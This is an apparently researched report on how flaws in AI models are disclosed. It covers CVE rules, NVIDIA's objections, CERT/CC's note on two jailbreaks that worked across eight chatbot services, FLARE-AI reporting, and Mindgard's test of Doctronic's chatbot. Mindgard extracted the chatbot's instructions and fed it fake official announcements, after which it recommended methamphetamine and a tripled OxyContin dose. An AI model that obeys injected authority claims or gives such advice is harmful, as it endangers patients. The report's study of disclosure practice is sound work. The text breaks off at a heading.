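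Trained models looked like more promising candidates for CVE identifiers, because a model can have a version number and stay in use for years. In one example, a T-shirt with a printed pattern hid its wearer from two widely used person detectors. An identifier for gradient descent could include only general precautions, but one for those detectors could include concrete advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, for which a deceptive pattern is harder to make.

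But one algorithm produces many models. As far as Spring and colleagues knew, an attacker who understood a model's defences could defeat them, so every released model would have at least one open CVE identifier, probably with a critical score. They worried that researchers might stop sharing models if they saw an identifier as a black mark. They still expected no more than several hundred new identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for ordinary flaws in 2019. Their estimate predates the spread of fine-tuned language models and is probably too low.

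Fine-tuning also makes it unclear how many identifiers a flaw should get. Under the current rules, products that share vulnerable code must share one identifier. Products that do not share it should get separate identifiers, as should products for which the CNA cannot tell. A symptom-checking assistant may inherit a dangerous behaviour from its base model even though fine-tuning has changed many of the weights, and the rules do not specify whether this counts as sharing code. If it does, one identifier covers the base model and every assistant built on it, and a clinic has to know which base model its assistant uses to recognise that the warning applies. If it does not, somebody has to test each assistant and assign it a separate identifier.

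### NVIDIA's argument against model CVEs

The chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes models and the software that runs them, rejects the idea almost entirely. Set out as premises, the argument in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* runs as follows:

One argument against giving a model flaw a CVE identifier is that a model under attack still performs inference as designed, so the vulnerability lies in the application that failed to control access to the model or catch malicious input.

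One argument against giving a model flaw a CVE identifier is that attackers exploit weaknesses shared by whole classes of models, so an identifier for one model only restates a known type of attack.

Premise 3: A CVE identifier should help users to identify and fix a problem, and an identifier for a model would not.

Conclusion: CVE identifiers should go to frameworks and applications, and almost never to models.

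NVIDIA supports the first premise by comparing the model to a database. When an attacker inserts a query through a badly written web form, the database answers correctly and the fault lies with the form. Those answers are correct because they meet the database's specification, but no specification makes "healthy" the correct answer for the marked X-ray. If "as designed" means only that the model combines its inputs with its weights, no model can ever fail, but by that standard the processor that ran Orthanc's faulty memory check was also working as designed. If it means that the model does the job the vendor sold it to do, the classifier has failed.

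NVIDIA has a stronger case about where to put some defences. Someone who wants to copy a model generally has to query it many times, and an application can limit or monitor those queries. A single altered X-ray is much harder for an application to detect, and CERT/CC warned in its gradient descent note that pre-processing the input does not stop an attacker who knows about the pre-processing. The vendor would probably have to change the model, and the hospital would want to know which version contained the change.

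The second premise would also rule out CVE identifiers for buffer overflows, which are a known class of weakness too. Yet two web browsers with buffer overflows get separate identifiers, because each identifier records that a particular version of a product has the weakness in a particular place. No such fact exists for gradient descent in general, and there NVIDIA's view matches that of the CERT/CC analysts who wanted a CWE entry. The X-ray classifier's flaw is specific enough to record, since the mark works on version 2.3 and may not work on a competitor's product. A hospital could act on a report about the classifier it uses, but it learns little from hearing that all image classifiers can be fooled.

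The CVE rules are less strict than the third premise. A CNA should assign an identifier even if nobody has a fix, as long as outsiders need to assess their risk. The hospital could have a radiologist check every image that the classifier labels healthy, or switch the classifier off until version 2.4 arrives. With an identifier, it could also be sure that the vendor, the regulator and other hospitals were referring to the same flaw.

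These benefits depend on the hospital knowing which model it runs. Spring and colleagues noted that proprietary products rarely reveal this. A clinic that has bought a symptom assistant from a health-software company may have no way to connect it to a CVE record about somebody else's base model. Identifiers can also waste staff time. If hospital policy allows 30 days to fix every critical CVE, staff cannot meet the deadline for a model flaw that has no fix, and they may spend time on it that they could have spent patching servers. NVIDIA's third premise therefore seems right for a base model inside another product, but wrong for a classifier that the hospital bought by name and version.

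NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights that an attacker has deliberately poisoned. It accepts that such a file is discrete and trackable enough that it "may warrant" a CVE identifier, but adds that checking where data and models come from is often the better tool. The current CVE rules similarly allow, but do not require, CNAs to treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

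The exception for poisoned models is hard to reconcile with the first premise, because a poisoned model also computes exactly what its weights dictate. It differs in that its flaw is reproducible and specific to one file, but an accidental flaw can be both too. If the X-ray classifier learned to associate the mark with healthy lungs because one clinic stamped its images that way, the danger to patients and the affected version would be the same as if an attacker had planted the association. NVIDIA could argue that deliberate poisoning is rare enough for each case to get a CVE identifier and that accidental flaws are not, but that is an argument about workload, and in making it NVIDIA would concede that some model flaws fit the CVE system.

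### Proofpoint, Cylance and two other products

CNAs have already assigned CVE identifiers to at least two problems that involve learned models. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, published on 30 March 2020, Proofpoint's email filter put its spam model's scores in message headers. An attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the model and study it to learn how to write emails that the original would score favourably. MITRE rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10.

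The record is poor. The vendor, product and version fields all read "n/a", and only the free-text description names Proofpoint, so a program that matched those fields against a company's software inventory would find nothing. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), classes the flaw as an "Incorrect Comparison", a category for code that compares two things wrongly. That category does not seem to describe a copied model.

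Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected but disputed that the attack would achieve much. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate one, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a second detection engine. It recommended a setting that stops mail to non-existent addresses from producing bounce messages that reveal the scores, and offered an option to remove the scores from the headers. Neither measure changes the model, as NVIDIA would predict. Customers could still use the identifier to find settings they could change, although the page's heading transposes two of its digits.

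CVE-2019-8760, which Spring and colleagues mention, fits NVIDIA's argument less well. It covers a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple reported fixing by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no further details, but it evidently repaired the models.

A model flaw can have a vendor, an affected version and a patch and still not get a CVE identifier, as happened with the Cylance antivirus program. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to make the program's neural network misclassify malicious files by appending certain text to them. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), also known as VU#489481, lists "None" under CVE identifiers. It gives a reported success rate of about 85%, against 50% in Cylance's own tests. Cylance patched the product within three days by adding checks for tampering, strengthening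 the model and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated", but CERT/CC disagreed because the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade detection. It advised customers to use other layers of detection as well.

Yet an earlier antivirus bypass did receive a CVE identifier. CIRCL's *CVE-2018-12239 (GCVE-0-2018-12239)* describes a way to alter a file so that an engine in Norton and Symantec products no longer recognises it. That engine relied on a database of known patterns rather than a neural network. Neither record gives a reason for the difference in treatment, which may only reflect who asked for an identifier. Today a CNA could not reject the Cylance case merely because a neural network was involved. It could cite rule 4.1.6 on imperfect detection, but the finder could reasonably reply that over-reliance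 on particular strings looks like a specific vulnerability in one implementation.

The Cylance flaw has no CVE identifier, but people can still refer to it by its CERT/CC number or as AVID-2023-V004, its entry in a database of AI failures. CERT/CC has also used its own number, VU#667211, for jailbreaks. However, many security processes depend on CVE identifiers alone. Every entry in the National Vulnerability Database must have one, and Spring and colleagues explain that agencies usually take "known" vulnerabilities in US government rules to mean the ones in that database. An agency running an unpatched copy of Cylance could therefore have complied with an order to fix all known vulnerabilities.

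### The draft playbook and CWE-1427

The CVE Program set up an AI Working Group in 2024 to settle such cases. The group surveyed its members on which AI-related problems they would give a CVE identifier, and the CVE Program (2025) reported in January 2025 that the results were "surprisingly mixed". The group then worked on a playbook for CNAs and planned to review a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records. The CVE Program expected a first draft of the playbook by 7 July.

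The Board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft concentrates on prompt injection and on bugs in the code that loads model files. The working group told the Board that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members asked for a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The August 2026 rules list six companion documents that CNAs may need to consult, but the playbook is not one of them.

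Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. The security company Zafran reports that the working group's early view was to classify these cases by their result. A case in which the attacker only gets past a filter is a detection bypass and generally gets no CVE identifier, while one that causes a conventional security failure, such as exposed personal data, can get one. A referral letter that makes a symptom assistant reveal another patient's record would therefore probably qualify, but a patient talking the assistant into approving a double dose probably would not. This division is workable for security teams, but it excludes the double-dose case, which a clinician might consider worse.

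A CVE record must also state the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably with a CWE entry. In 2020 Spring and colleagues could find only one entry about attacks on machine learning, CWE-1039, although a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard listed 11 kinds of deliberate attack. MITRE has since added CWE-1427 for prompt injection. It describes a product that builds prompts from outside text without ensuring that the language model can distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. A CNA can now use this class instead of an ill-fitting one such as "Incorrect Comparison". The weakness lies in how the product assembles its prompts, so the class suits the company that built the product better than the developer of the base model. It does not apply to X-ray classifiers or credit-scoring models, which have no prompts.

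*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a more radical option: a separate AI vulnerability database with its own "AI-CVE" numbers and fields for the model's type and version, the root cause and the affected products. Those fields would suit the X-ray case better than a standard CVE record does. However, hospital security tools already read CVE identifiers, and somebody would have to persuade their makers to support a second list.

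### A program under strain from a different problem

The CVE Program is deciding all this while it struggles with a surge of ordinary software bugs, many of them found with the help of AI. These bugs are faults in code, such as the memory errors in Orthanc, not flaws in AI models, but both take up the same analysts' limited time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites security engineer Jerry Gamblin's forecast of 70,135 new CVE identifiers in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, some participants described tenfold increases in reports. They complained of duplicates, false positives and polished but mistaken submissions. They also described backlogs in publishing records and in enriching them with severity scores and product details, which the National Vulnerability Database does for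 many users. Some found AI helpful for drafting records and reproducing bugs, but not enough to offset the extra volume.

Gamblin told the forum that talk of a catastrophe was misplaced because CVE is a naming system, and a longer list of names does not mean more danger. Figures from the security firm VulnCheck, reported by The Next Web, give his view some support. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that the firm attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities.

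The CVE Program has also drawn up a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, in which leading AI companies could assign CVE identifiers to bugs that their systems find in other people's software. The companies would need humans to validate the findings, and could not assign identifiers to flaws in the products of a vendor that is a CNA. The pilot does not address flaws in the AI companies' own models.

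Model flaws account for a small share of CVE records so far. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 1.57% were relevant to AI, mostly because of traditional vulnerabilities. Spring and colleagues expected several hundred model identifiers a year, which would add less than 1% to Gamblin's forecast for 2026. However, a model flaw can take far longer to confirm than a memory error, so model flaws add more work than the number of records suggests. Under the rules, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning an identifier, but only after a reasonable effort to decide. CNAs of last resort may limit that effort when resources are short.

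## Who has to be told

A finder can report a model flaw without a CVE identifier, but someone has to receive the report. The CVD process is designed for reports that go to a vendor who can also fix the flaw, as Orthanc's developers could. But a hospital's symptom assistant usually combines the work of several companies, and the one that sold it to the hospital may be unable to change what the model has learned.

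### One flaw in a chain of suppliers

Suppose a lab trains a base model on text that includes some bad advice about medicines. The model learns the false rule that patients who miss a dose of a blood thinner should double the next one, which can cause dangerous bleeding. A health-AI company fine-tunes the model on clinical conversations, but none of them covers missed doses, so the error remains. A software firm builds the fine-tuned model into a messaging product and writes the model's standing instructions. A hospital buys the product, adds its own leaflets and has a nurse check one message in twenty. A patient asks about a missed tablet, follows the advice to double the next dose and ends up in the emergency department.

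| Link | What it can see | What it can change | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Its own tests, but probably not the hospital's messages | The base model's weights | Little, unless the case becomes public |
| Health-AI company | The model's answers before and after fine-tuning | The fine-tuned weights | Some customers |
| Software firm | Message logs, if its contracts allow | Instructions and filters for every hospital that uses the product | Customers, and perhaps a lawsuit |
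| Hospital | The message, the patient's record and the bleed | Leaflets, the share of messages a nurse checks, and whether the assistant runs at all | Patients' trust, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Patient | One message | Only whether to follow the advice | Their health |

Each company has a legitimate reason to pass the report on to another. The lab may have ruled out medical use in its model card, the health-AI company did not introduce the error, and the software firm did not train any model.

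Who gets protected depends on whom the finder tells. The software firm could add an instruction, perhaps within a day, that sends every question about missed doses to a pharmacist. That would protect the hospitals that use its software, but a pharmacy chain that uses the same fine-tuned model in another product would remain exposed. If the finder tells only the lab, the lab may correct the flaw in its next base model, which the health-AI company might not adopt for a year. The finder should probably tell the hospital first, because the hospital can switch the assistant off the same evening, even though it can't fix the cause.

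An outside finder may not know that these companies exist, since the patient sees only the hospital's name. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need more than a model's name to act on a report. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers want to know the version, the access route and the user's location, which affects which laws apply. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but none for these details. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also doubted that the person reporting a problem could tell whether training data or the system's standing instructions had caused it.

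Lending has a similar chain, but the bank and the applicant at the end of it see less evidence of a flaw. A bank may buy a credit score from one company and run it inside loan software from another. If the score is too low for people who have recently moved house, the bank refuses some applicants who would have repaid. It never finds out, because it cannot observe repayments on loans it did not make. The refused applicants may not know that a model was involved.

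### Two jailbreaks, eight services and one statement

The blood-thinner error spreads because several products use weights descended from the same base model. Someone who finds an inherited flaw like this can start by telling the lab that trained the base model. A flaw can also be shared by models that different labs trained separately. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) attributes these "transferable" flaws to similar training data or architectures. They have no single source, so the finder has to tell every lab separately or find a coordinator to do it.

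The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) took on such a case in 2025. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211) describes two ways of framing a conversation that bypassed the safeguards of many AI services with almost identical wording. David Kuzsmar reported the first, which worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which worked on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many services.

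CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' notice, Meta 38 and X 17. The note does not explain why the dates differ. CERT/CC may have notified each vendor once someone confirmed that its service was affected, but a vendor notified later has less time to respond before the shared deadline.

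The note lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services, but Microsoft is not one of the seven companies in its vendor section. Microsoft had built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so it was in roughly the same position as the software firm in the hospital example. CERT/CC may have contacted Microsoft without recording it, or may have expected OpenAI to deal with the problem, but the public record doesn't show which.

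Of the seven listed vendors, only DeepSeek supplied a statement, dated 27 March. The finder's example apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and standing instructions. DeepSeek concluded that these were hallucinations and that no information had leaked. It called the case a traditional jailbreak rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

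DeepSeek was therefore disputing the label more than the behaviour. The note's vendor section lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one jailbreak and "Unknown" for the other, while the description lists it as affected by both. CERT/CC also publishes its notes in a machine-readable format, so a hospital whose security software read only the status field could conclude that DeepSeek's model was safe from a jailbreak that DeepSeek had largely acknowledged.

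CERT/CC lists the other six vendors as "Unknown" and notes that it had received no statement from them. Yet under "Solution", it wrote that a number of the vendors had commented on the problem and changed their services to block it. Some of them may have replied privately, or CERT/CC may have seen the jailbreaks stop working. But the only published statement does not announce a specific change, so readers cannot tell which services changed or when. It is also unclear whether any changes reached the models that other companies build on, or only the vendors' own chat services. A hospital whose assistant is based on one of these models would need to know that before deciding whether to act.

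The note still had advantages over private reports. The two finders did not have to contact seven companies themselves, and anyone can see which statements are missing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that when Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. Nobody else would have known about that report if he had not written about it.

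Telling a second company can also create legal problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic require non-disclosure agreements in their bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether those agreements let a finder warn another lab whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model explicitly allows this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how much the members use the arrangement. Even if they use it heavily, a health-software firm outside the forum depends on a member lab to pass the warning on.

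### Twelve ways to report the same flaw

The FLARE-AI study by Longpre and colleagues compares 12 reporting systems, which differ in the kinds of flaw they accept and in whose products they cover. Four belong to AI developers, and each accepts reports only about its own company's products. The other eight accept reports about any system. They include the general reporting channels of CERT/CC and CISA, MITRE's ATLAS project on attacks against AI, Mozilla's bounty program 0DIN, and several databases of AI failures. The OECD's entry is a reporting framework that some governments, including the Netherlands, use internally, so the public cannot submit reports through it.

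| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Sharing with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty program | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
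| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC Repository | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, which could deter a nurse from reporting a product their employer bought. One of the three, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), accepts pseudonyms on its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* but gives the reporter's contact details to vendors unless the reporter objects.

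Nine systems provide a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Sharing is probably less common than the second figure suggests, because Longpre and colleagues counted stated processes and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

The number of fields ranges from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's. Longer forms help recipients reproduce a problem, but people are less likely to finish them. Recipients told the researchers they need to know whether a finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include that question. The researchers viewed most of the forms in mid-2025, so some may have changed since.

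Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were 14 academics and nine employees of AI developers. The others came from coordination bodies, incident databases, safety organisations, bounty platforms and policy or standards groups. Some security researchers used early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had already found. The published list of organisations includes no hospital, bank or patients' group, so the study is better evidence of what finders and AI companies need than of what deployers need.

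### How FLARE-AI handles a report

Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built, goes through eight steps. They first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

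Reports fall into four types, depending on the other two answers. The blood-thinner case is a real-world incident because it injured a patient and involved no attacker. If a nurse had caught the error in testing, it would have been a hazard. A jailbreak is a vulnerability until someone uses it to cause harm, when it becomes a security incident.

The reporter then enters contact details, which are optional, and the affected system. After security researchers complained that forms forced people to guess, the developers added an "unknown" option for the model. Later questions cover the kind of harm, its severity for individuals and for society, who was affected, how to reproduce the behaviour and whether the reporter plans to publish. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30, and the tool hides those that do not apply. It also links to the vendor's policies so that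 the reporter can check whether the behaviour violates them.

The tool turns these answers into a report in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each fact so that software can read it and links related facts, such as a model and the company that makes it. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, a researcher has extracted part of the weights of two OpenAI models. The report labels the problem as high severity and "uncommon" and includes a plan to publish within 30 days. CERT/CC or an incident database can convert these fields to its own format without retyping the report.

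In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. It suggests the developer if the reporter names a model, CERT/CC if the flaw is a security vulnerability, and incident databases if the flaw has caused actual harm. The reporter can change the list before sending the report, or download the report without sending it. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

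Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains what happens to a report sent to CERT/CC. Staff review it in VINCE, the centre's case-handling platform, and, if they think it warranted, coordinate disclosure among developers, vendors and the companies that build models into products. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI team, points out that someone who finds a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors' systems share it. CERT/CC can look across vendors, and can inform users by issuing CVE identifiers and public notes. Public notes may be the more realistic option for model flaws, because these flaws have rarely received identifiers.

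In the blood-thinner case, a nurse would probably name the hospital's assistant and choose "unknown" for the model. FLARE-AI would then have no developer to select, and CERT/CC would have to work out the supply chain by asking the hospital and the software firm. FLARE-AI saves the most effort when the finder already knows which model is at fault. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, programming interfaces or shared training data. That work would cover much of what a hospital needs.

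FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. It does not prepare submissions for particular regulators, so anyone who legally owes a report, such as a hospital reporting to a medical regulator, must file it separately. Its developers have not measured whether it increases the number of reports or gets flaws fixed sooner. They used test sessions to find confusing wording and missing options, but could not measure either effect that way.

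### A central office for AI flaws

Even with a reporting form, someone has to work out which companies a flaw affects and keep asking them until they respond. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 paper by 34 authors that proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to do this. People who find flaws would send it standardised reports, and it would forward them to the affected parties in the supply chain, including data providers, system developers and model hubs (sites where people download models). The public would learn of the flaws after a delay. Stanford HAI describes the centre as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and for developers' efforts to fix them. Such a record for VU#667211 would have shown which vendors made changes and what they changed.

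Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies often build general-purpose models into products without the public knowing, so it is hard to list everyone who should receive a report. The center would have the same difficulty as the nurse, but it could ask each lab who its customers are and keep the answers for later reports. The labs might refuse, since customer lists are commercially sensitive.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar body for jailbreaks. It would judge their severity by a common standard, notify all affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each model's fixes took. The labs would fund the rewards. The body would check the identity of everyone who submits a report. Identity checks make sense for findings about biological weapons, but they would discourage a nurse who wants to remain anonymous. Longpre and Appel, by contrast, want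 AI companies to accept anonymous reports.

The most obvious objection to any central office is that it may hold many unfixed flaws in one place. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, raised this objection to Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. She told Cybersecurity Dive that a central collection of unpatched vulnerabilities is "a juicy target for adversaries", who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand projects and companies. The same objection applies to a collection of working jailbreaks.

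Longpre and colleagues accept that centralising flaw reports creates a target for attackers, which is partly why they designed FLARE-AI without a central store. This protects FLARE-AI, but the recipients still have to store the reports. One recipient is VINCE, which Cybersecurity Dive described as the core of the Gold Eagle program when it launched. Reports about many models could therefore end up in the database Moussouris was worried about.

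The harm a stolen report could do depends on the flaw. A thief who learned that an assistant gives bad advice about blood thinners would gain very little, while a universal jailbreak might work on half a dozen services. A coordination center could tightly restrict access to jailbreak reports and immediately send reports like the one about blood thinners to the people who most need them, such as hospitals. It would then have fewer secrets to protect.

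A staff shortage may be a more immediate problem. Moussouris said CERT/CC did not have enough funded analysts for a program of Gold Eagle's size, and Cybersecurity Dive reported submissions could wait weeks or months for review. A model flaw may need hundreds of test cases before anybody can confirm it, so a center for AI flaws would probably need more staff time per report. CISA's separate platform also divides the official routes, because since 17 November 2026 finders have had to use it for any report they want CISA to act on.

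In the US Congress, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support voluntary reporting of AI flaws and to develop a national database or adapt an existing one. Its definition of a flaw is almost identical to that of Longpre and colleagues and does not require an attacker or an injury. The committee approved the bill without opposition.

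The sponsors describe the program as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*. The bill's text is broader and also mentions universities, nonprofits, civil society groups and public bodies, so a hospital or patients' organisation could plausibly take part. But a voluntary database would not oblige developers to warn hospitals, and a hospital would need to know which model it uses to search for that model's flaws.

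### Whether the warning reaches the people affected

Patients can file reports through FLARE-AI but are not among its recipients, which are developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. Transluce promises advance notice of serious flaws to AI developers, not to the organisations that use their models. A hospital may still hear of a flaw through a public notice, or if one of those recipients passes the warning on. But the notice may not help much. VU#667211, for example, names consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude, so a hospital that bought its assistant under a software firm's brand would not recognise its product there.

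Only the hospital can identify the patients who need to know, because the lab does not have their names and, for privacy reasons, should not. The hospital can search its message records for people who asked about missed doses, check their prescriptions and call those at risk. Similarly, a bank that learns its credit score was wrong for people who had recently moved can find those it refused and invite them to reapply. A public notice about the score would mean little to borrowers who do not know which score the bank used.

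Each company knows its direct customers, so the simplest arrangement may be for each to warn the next. The lab would tell the health-AI company, which would tell the software firm, which would tell the hospital. Contracts could require suppliers to pass on relevant warnings within a few days, and a hospital could ask for the name and version of the base model before it buys. This fails when a company has downloaded freely available weights, because the lab may have no record of who has them. A model hub might be able to warn some of those users, which is a good reason to tell hubs too.

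A large hospital may run dozens of products with AI components, and if it received every report, its staff would soon ignore warnings that did not tell them what to do. Warnings to patients need even more care. A patient who hears only that an AI assistant gave bad advice about blood thinners may stop taking them, which could be as dangerous as doubling the dose. The hospital has to tell patients what was wrong and what to do instead, and it can only do that if the report it receives describes the error in clinical terms.

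## Permission to test, and proof that the deployed system has the flaw

The researchers who found the Orthanc flaws could download the server, run it on their own computers and send it made-up images. Its open-source licence permits that, the tests involved no patients, and a hospital could tell from the version number whether it ran the same code. Someone who suspects a flaw in a model used by a hospital or bank has to separately obtain access to the system, legal permission to probe it, and evidence that the system they tested is the one in use.

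### Why outsiders struggle to test these systems

Anyone can open an account with a consumer chatbot, but many of these products are sold only to institutions, so an independent researcher usually cannot buy a chest X-ray classifier or a hospital risk score. A hospital that has bought one may have signed a contract that forbids sharing test results. A nurse there has access but probably not permission to run tests, and if the nurse enters an invented patient to test the score, colleagues may act on the false record.

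A finder can show that an assistant gives dangerous advice about blood thinners by asking it about an invented patient. But a finder needs hundreds of real X-rays with confirmed diagnoses to show that a classifier misses more pneumonia than its vendor claims, and privacy law generally keeps hospitals from sharing those with outsiders.

Testing a bank from outside carries its own legal risk. The obvious way to find out whether a credit score penalises people who have recently moved house is to submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in that fact, but knowingly making a false statement on a bank loan application is a federal crime in the United States. Organisations that test lenders for discrimination often avoid this risk by having people ask about loans without applying. The bank may then never run the scoring model on the testers' details.

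Even a finder with access and permission has tested only one installation. Another hospital may have recalibrated its risk score or chosen a different alarm threshold. A symptom assistant's answers depend on each clinic's standing instructions and leaflets, and a vendor that hosts the model can replace it overnight without changing the product's name. The finder can record the date, the settings and any version number on the screen, and can repeat each test several times. The results are then good evidence about that installation, but weaker evidence about others. A vendor can always reply that the system in use differs from the one tested, and an outsider may have no way to check. The makers of a prescription service in Utah gave that reply in 2026.

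### Mindgard's test of Doctronic

On 6 January 2026 Utah announced that it would let an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York start-up, renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system take part legally in such decisions. The state used a regulatory sandbox, in which officials waive particular laws for a company for a limited time and monitor the results. The system can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

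Utah residents use the service through its website, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They confirm their identity, a chatbot asks about their medical history, and the software looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. An outside tester would therefore need to live in Utah and have a valid prescription, and a successful test could end with real medicine waiting at a pharmacy.

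Mindgard, a London firm that sells AI security testing, instead tested Doctronic's free public chatbot, which answers health questions for people across the country. Mindgard ran the test on 9 January, three days after the state's announcement. According to its *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, the testers extracted about sixty pages of the chatbot's standing instructions and then got it to accept invented announcements from official-sounding bodies. The chatbot went on to repeat a vaccine conspiracy theory, recommend methamphetamine for social withdrawal and triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin.

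The tripled dose also appeared in the summary that the chatbot prepares for a physician before a video consultation. This is more worrying than the chat, because the physician would see the dose as the software's recommendation rather than the patient's request. Mindgard found that Doctronic stored the summary and fed it into the same user's later chats. The testers did not request any prescriptions or interfere with real consultations, so they did not find out whether a physician would have caught the error.

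According to Mindgard's timeline, the firm filed a support ticket on 23 January asking how Doctronic preferred to receive vulnerability reports. An employee asked for more information, Mindgard sent a PDF the same day, and the employee replied that the internal team had it. On 25 January an automated message closed the ticket. Mindgard wrote on 27 January that the problem remained and that it intended to publish, and on 29 January another automated message closed the ticket. Mindgard published its report on 3 March, 39 days after first contact.

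Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and welcomes responsible disclosure. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* does not include an explanation from him of why the tickets were closed. Doctronic's engineers may have read the PDF and worked on the problem without replying, but Mindgard's timeline records no further contact from them.

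Mindgard could have tried harder too. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets it bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC when a vendor does not respond to at least three attempts over 30 days or more, but its timeline records no such step. The policy also gives both 30 and 90 days as the time before publication, and Mindgard waited at least 30 days but well under 90.

Mindgard probably did not have permission for the test. Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, require users to get written permission before they reverse engineer the service, circumvent its protective measures or give it false information. Users must also live in the United States and use the service for personal, noncommercial purposes. The terms may have been different in January, but Mindgard, a London security firm, could hardly have complied with these. Testing the chatbot with an imaginary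 patient would also break the rule on false information. Doctronic does not appear to have threatened legal action, but the terms might have deterred a more cautious researcher.

### Doctronic's reply

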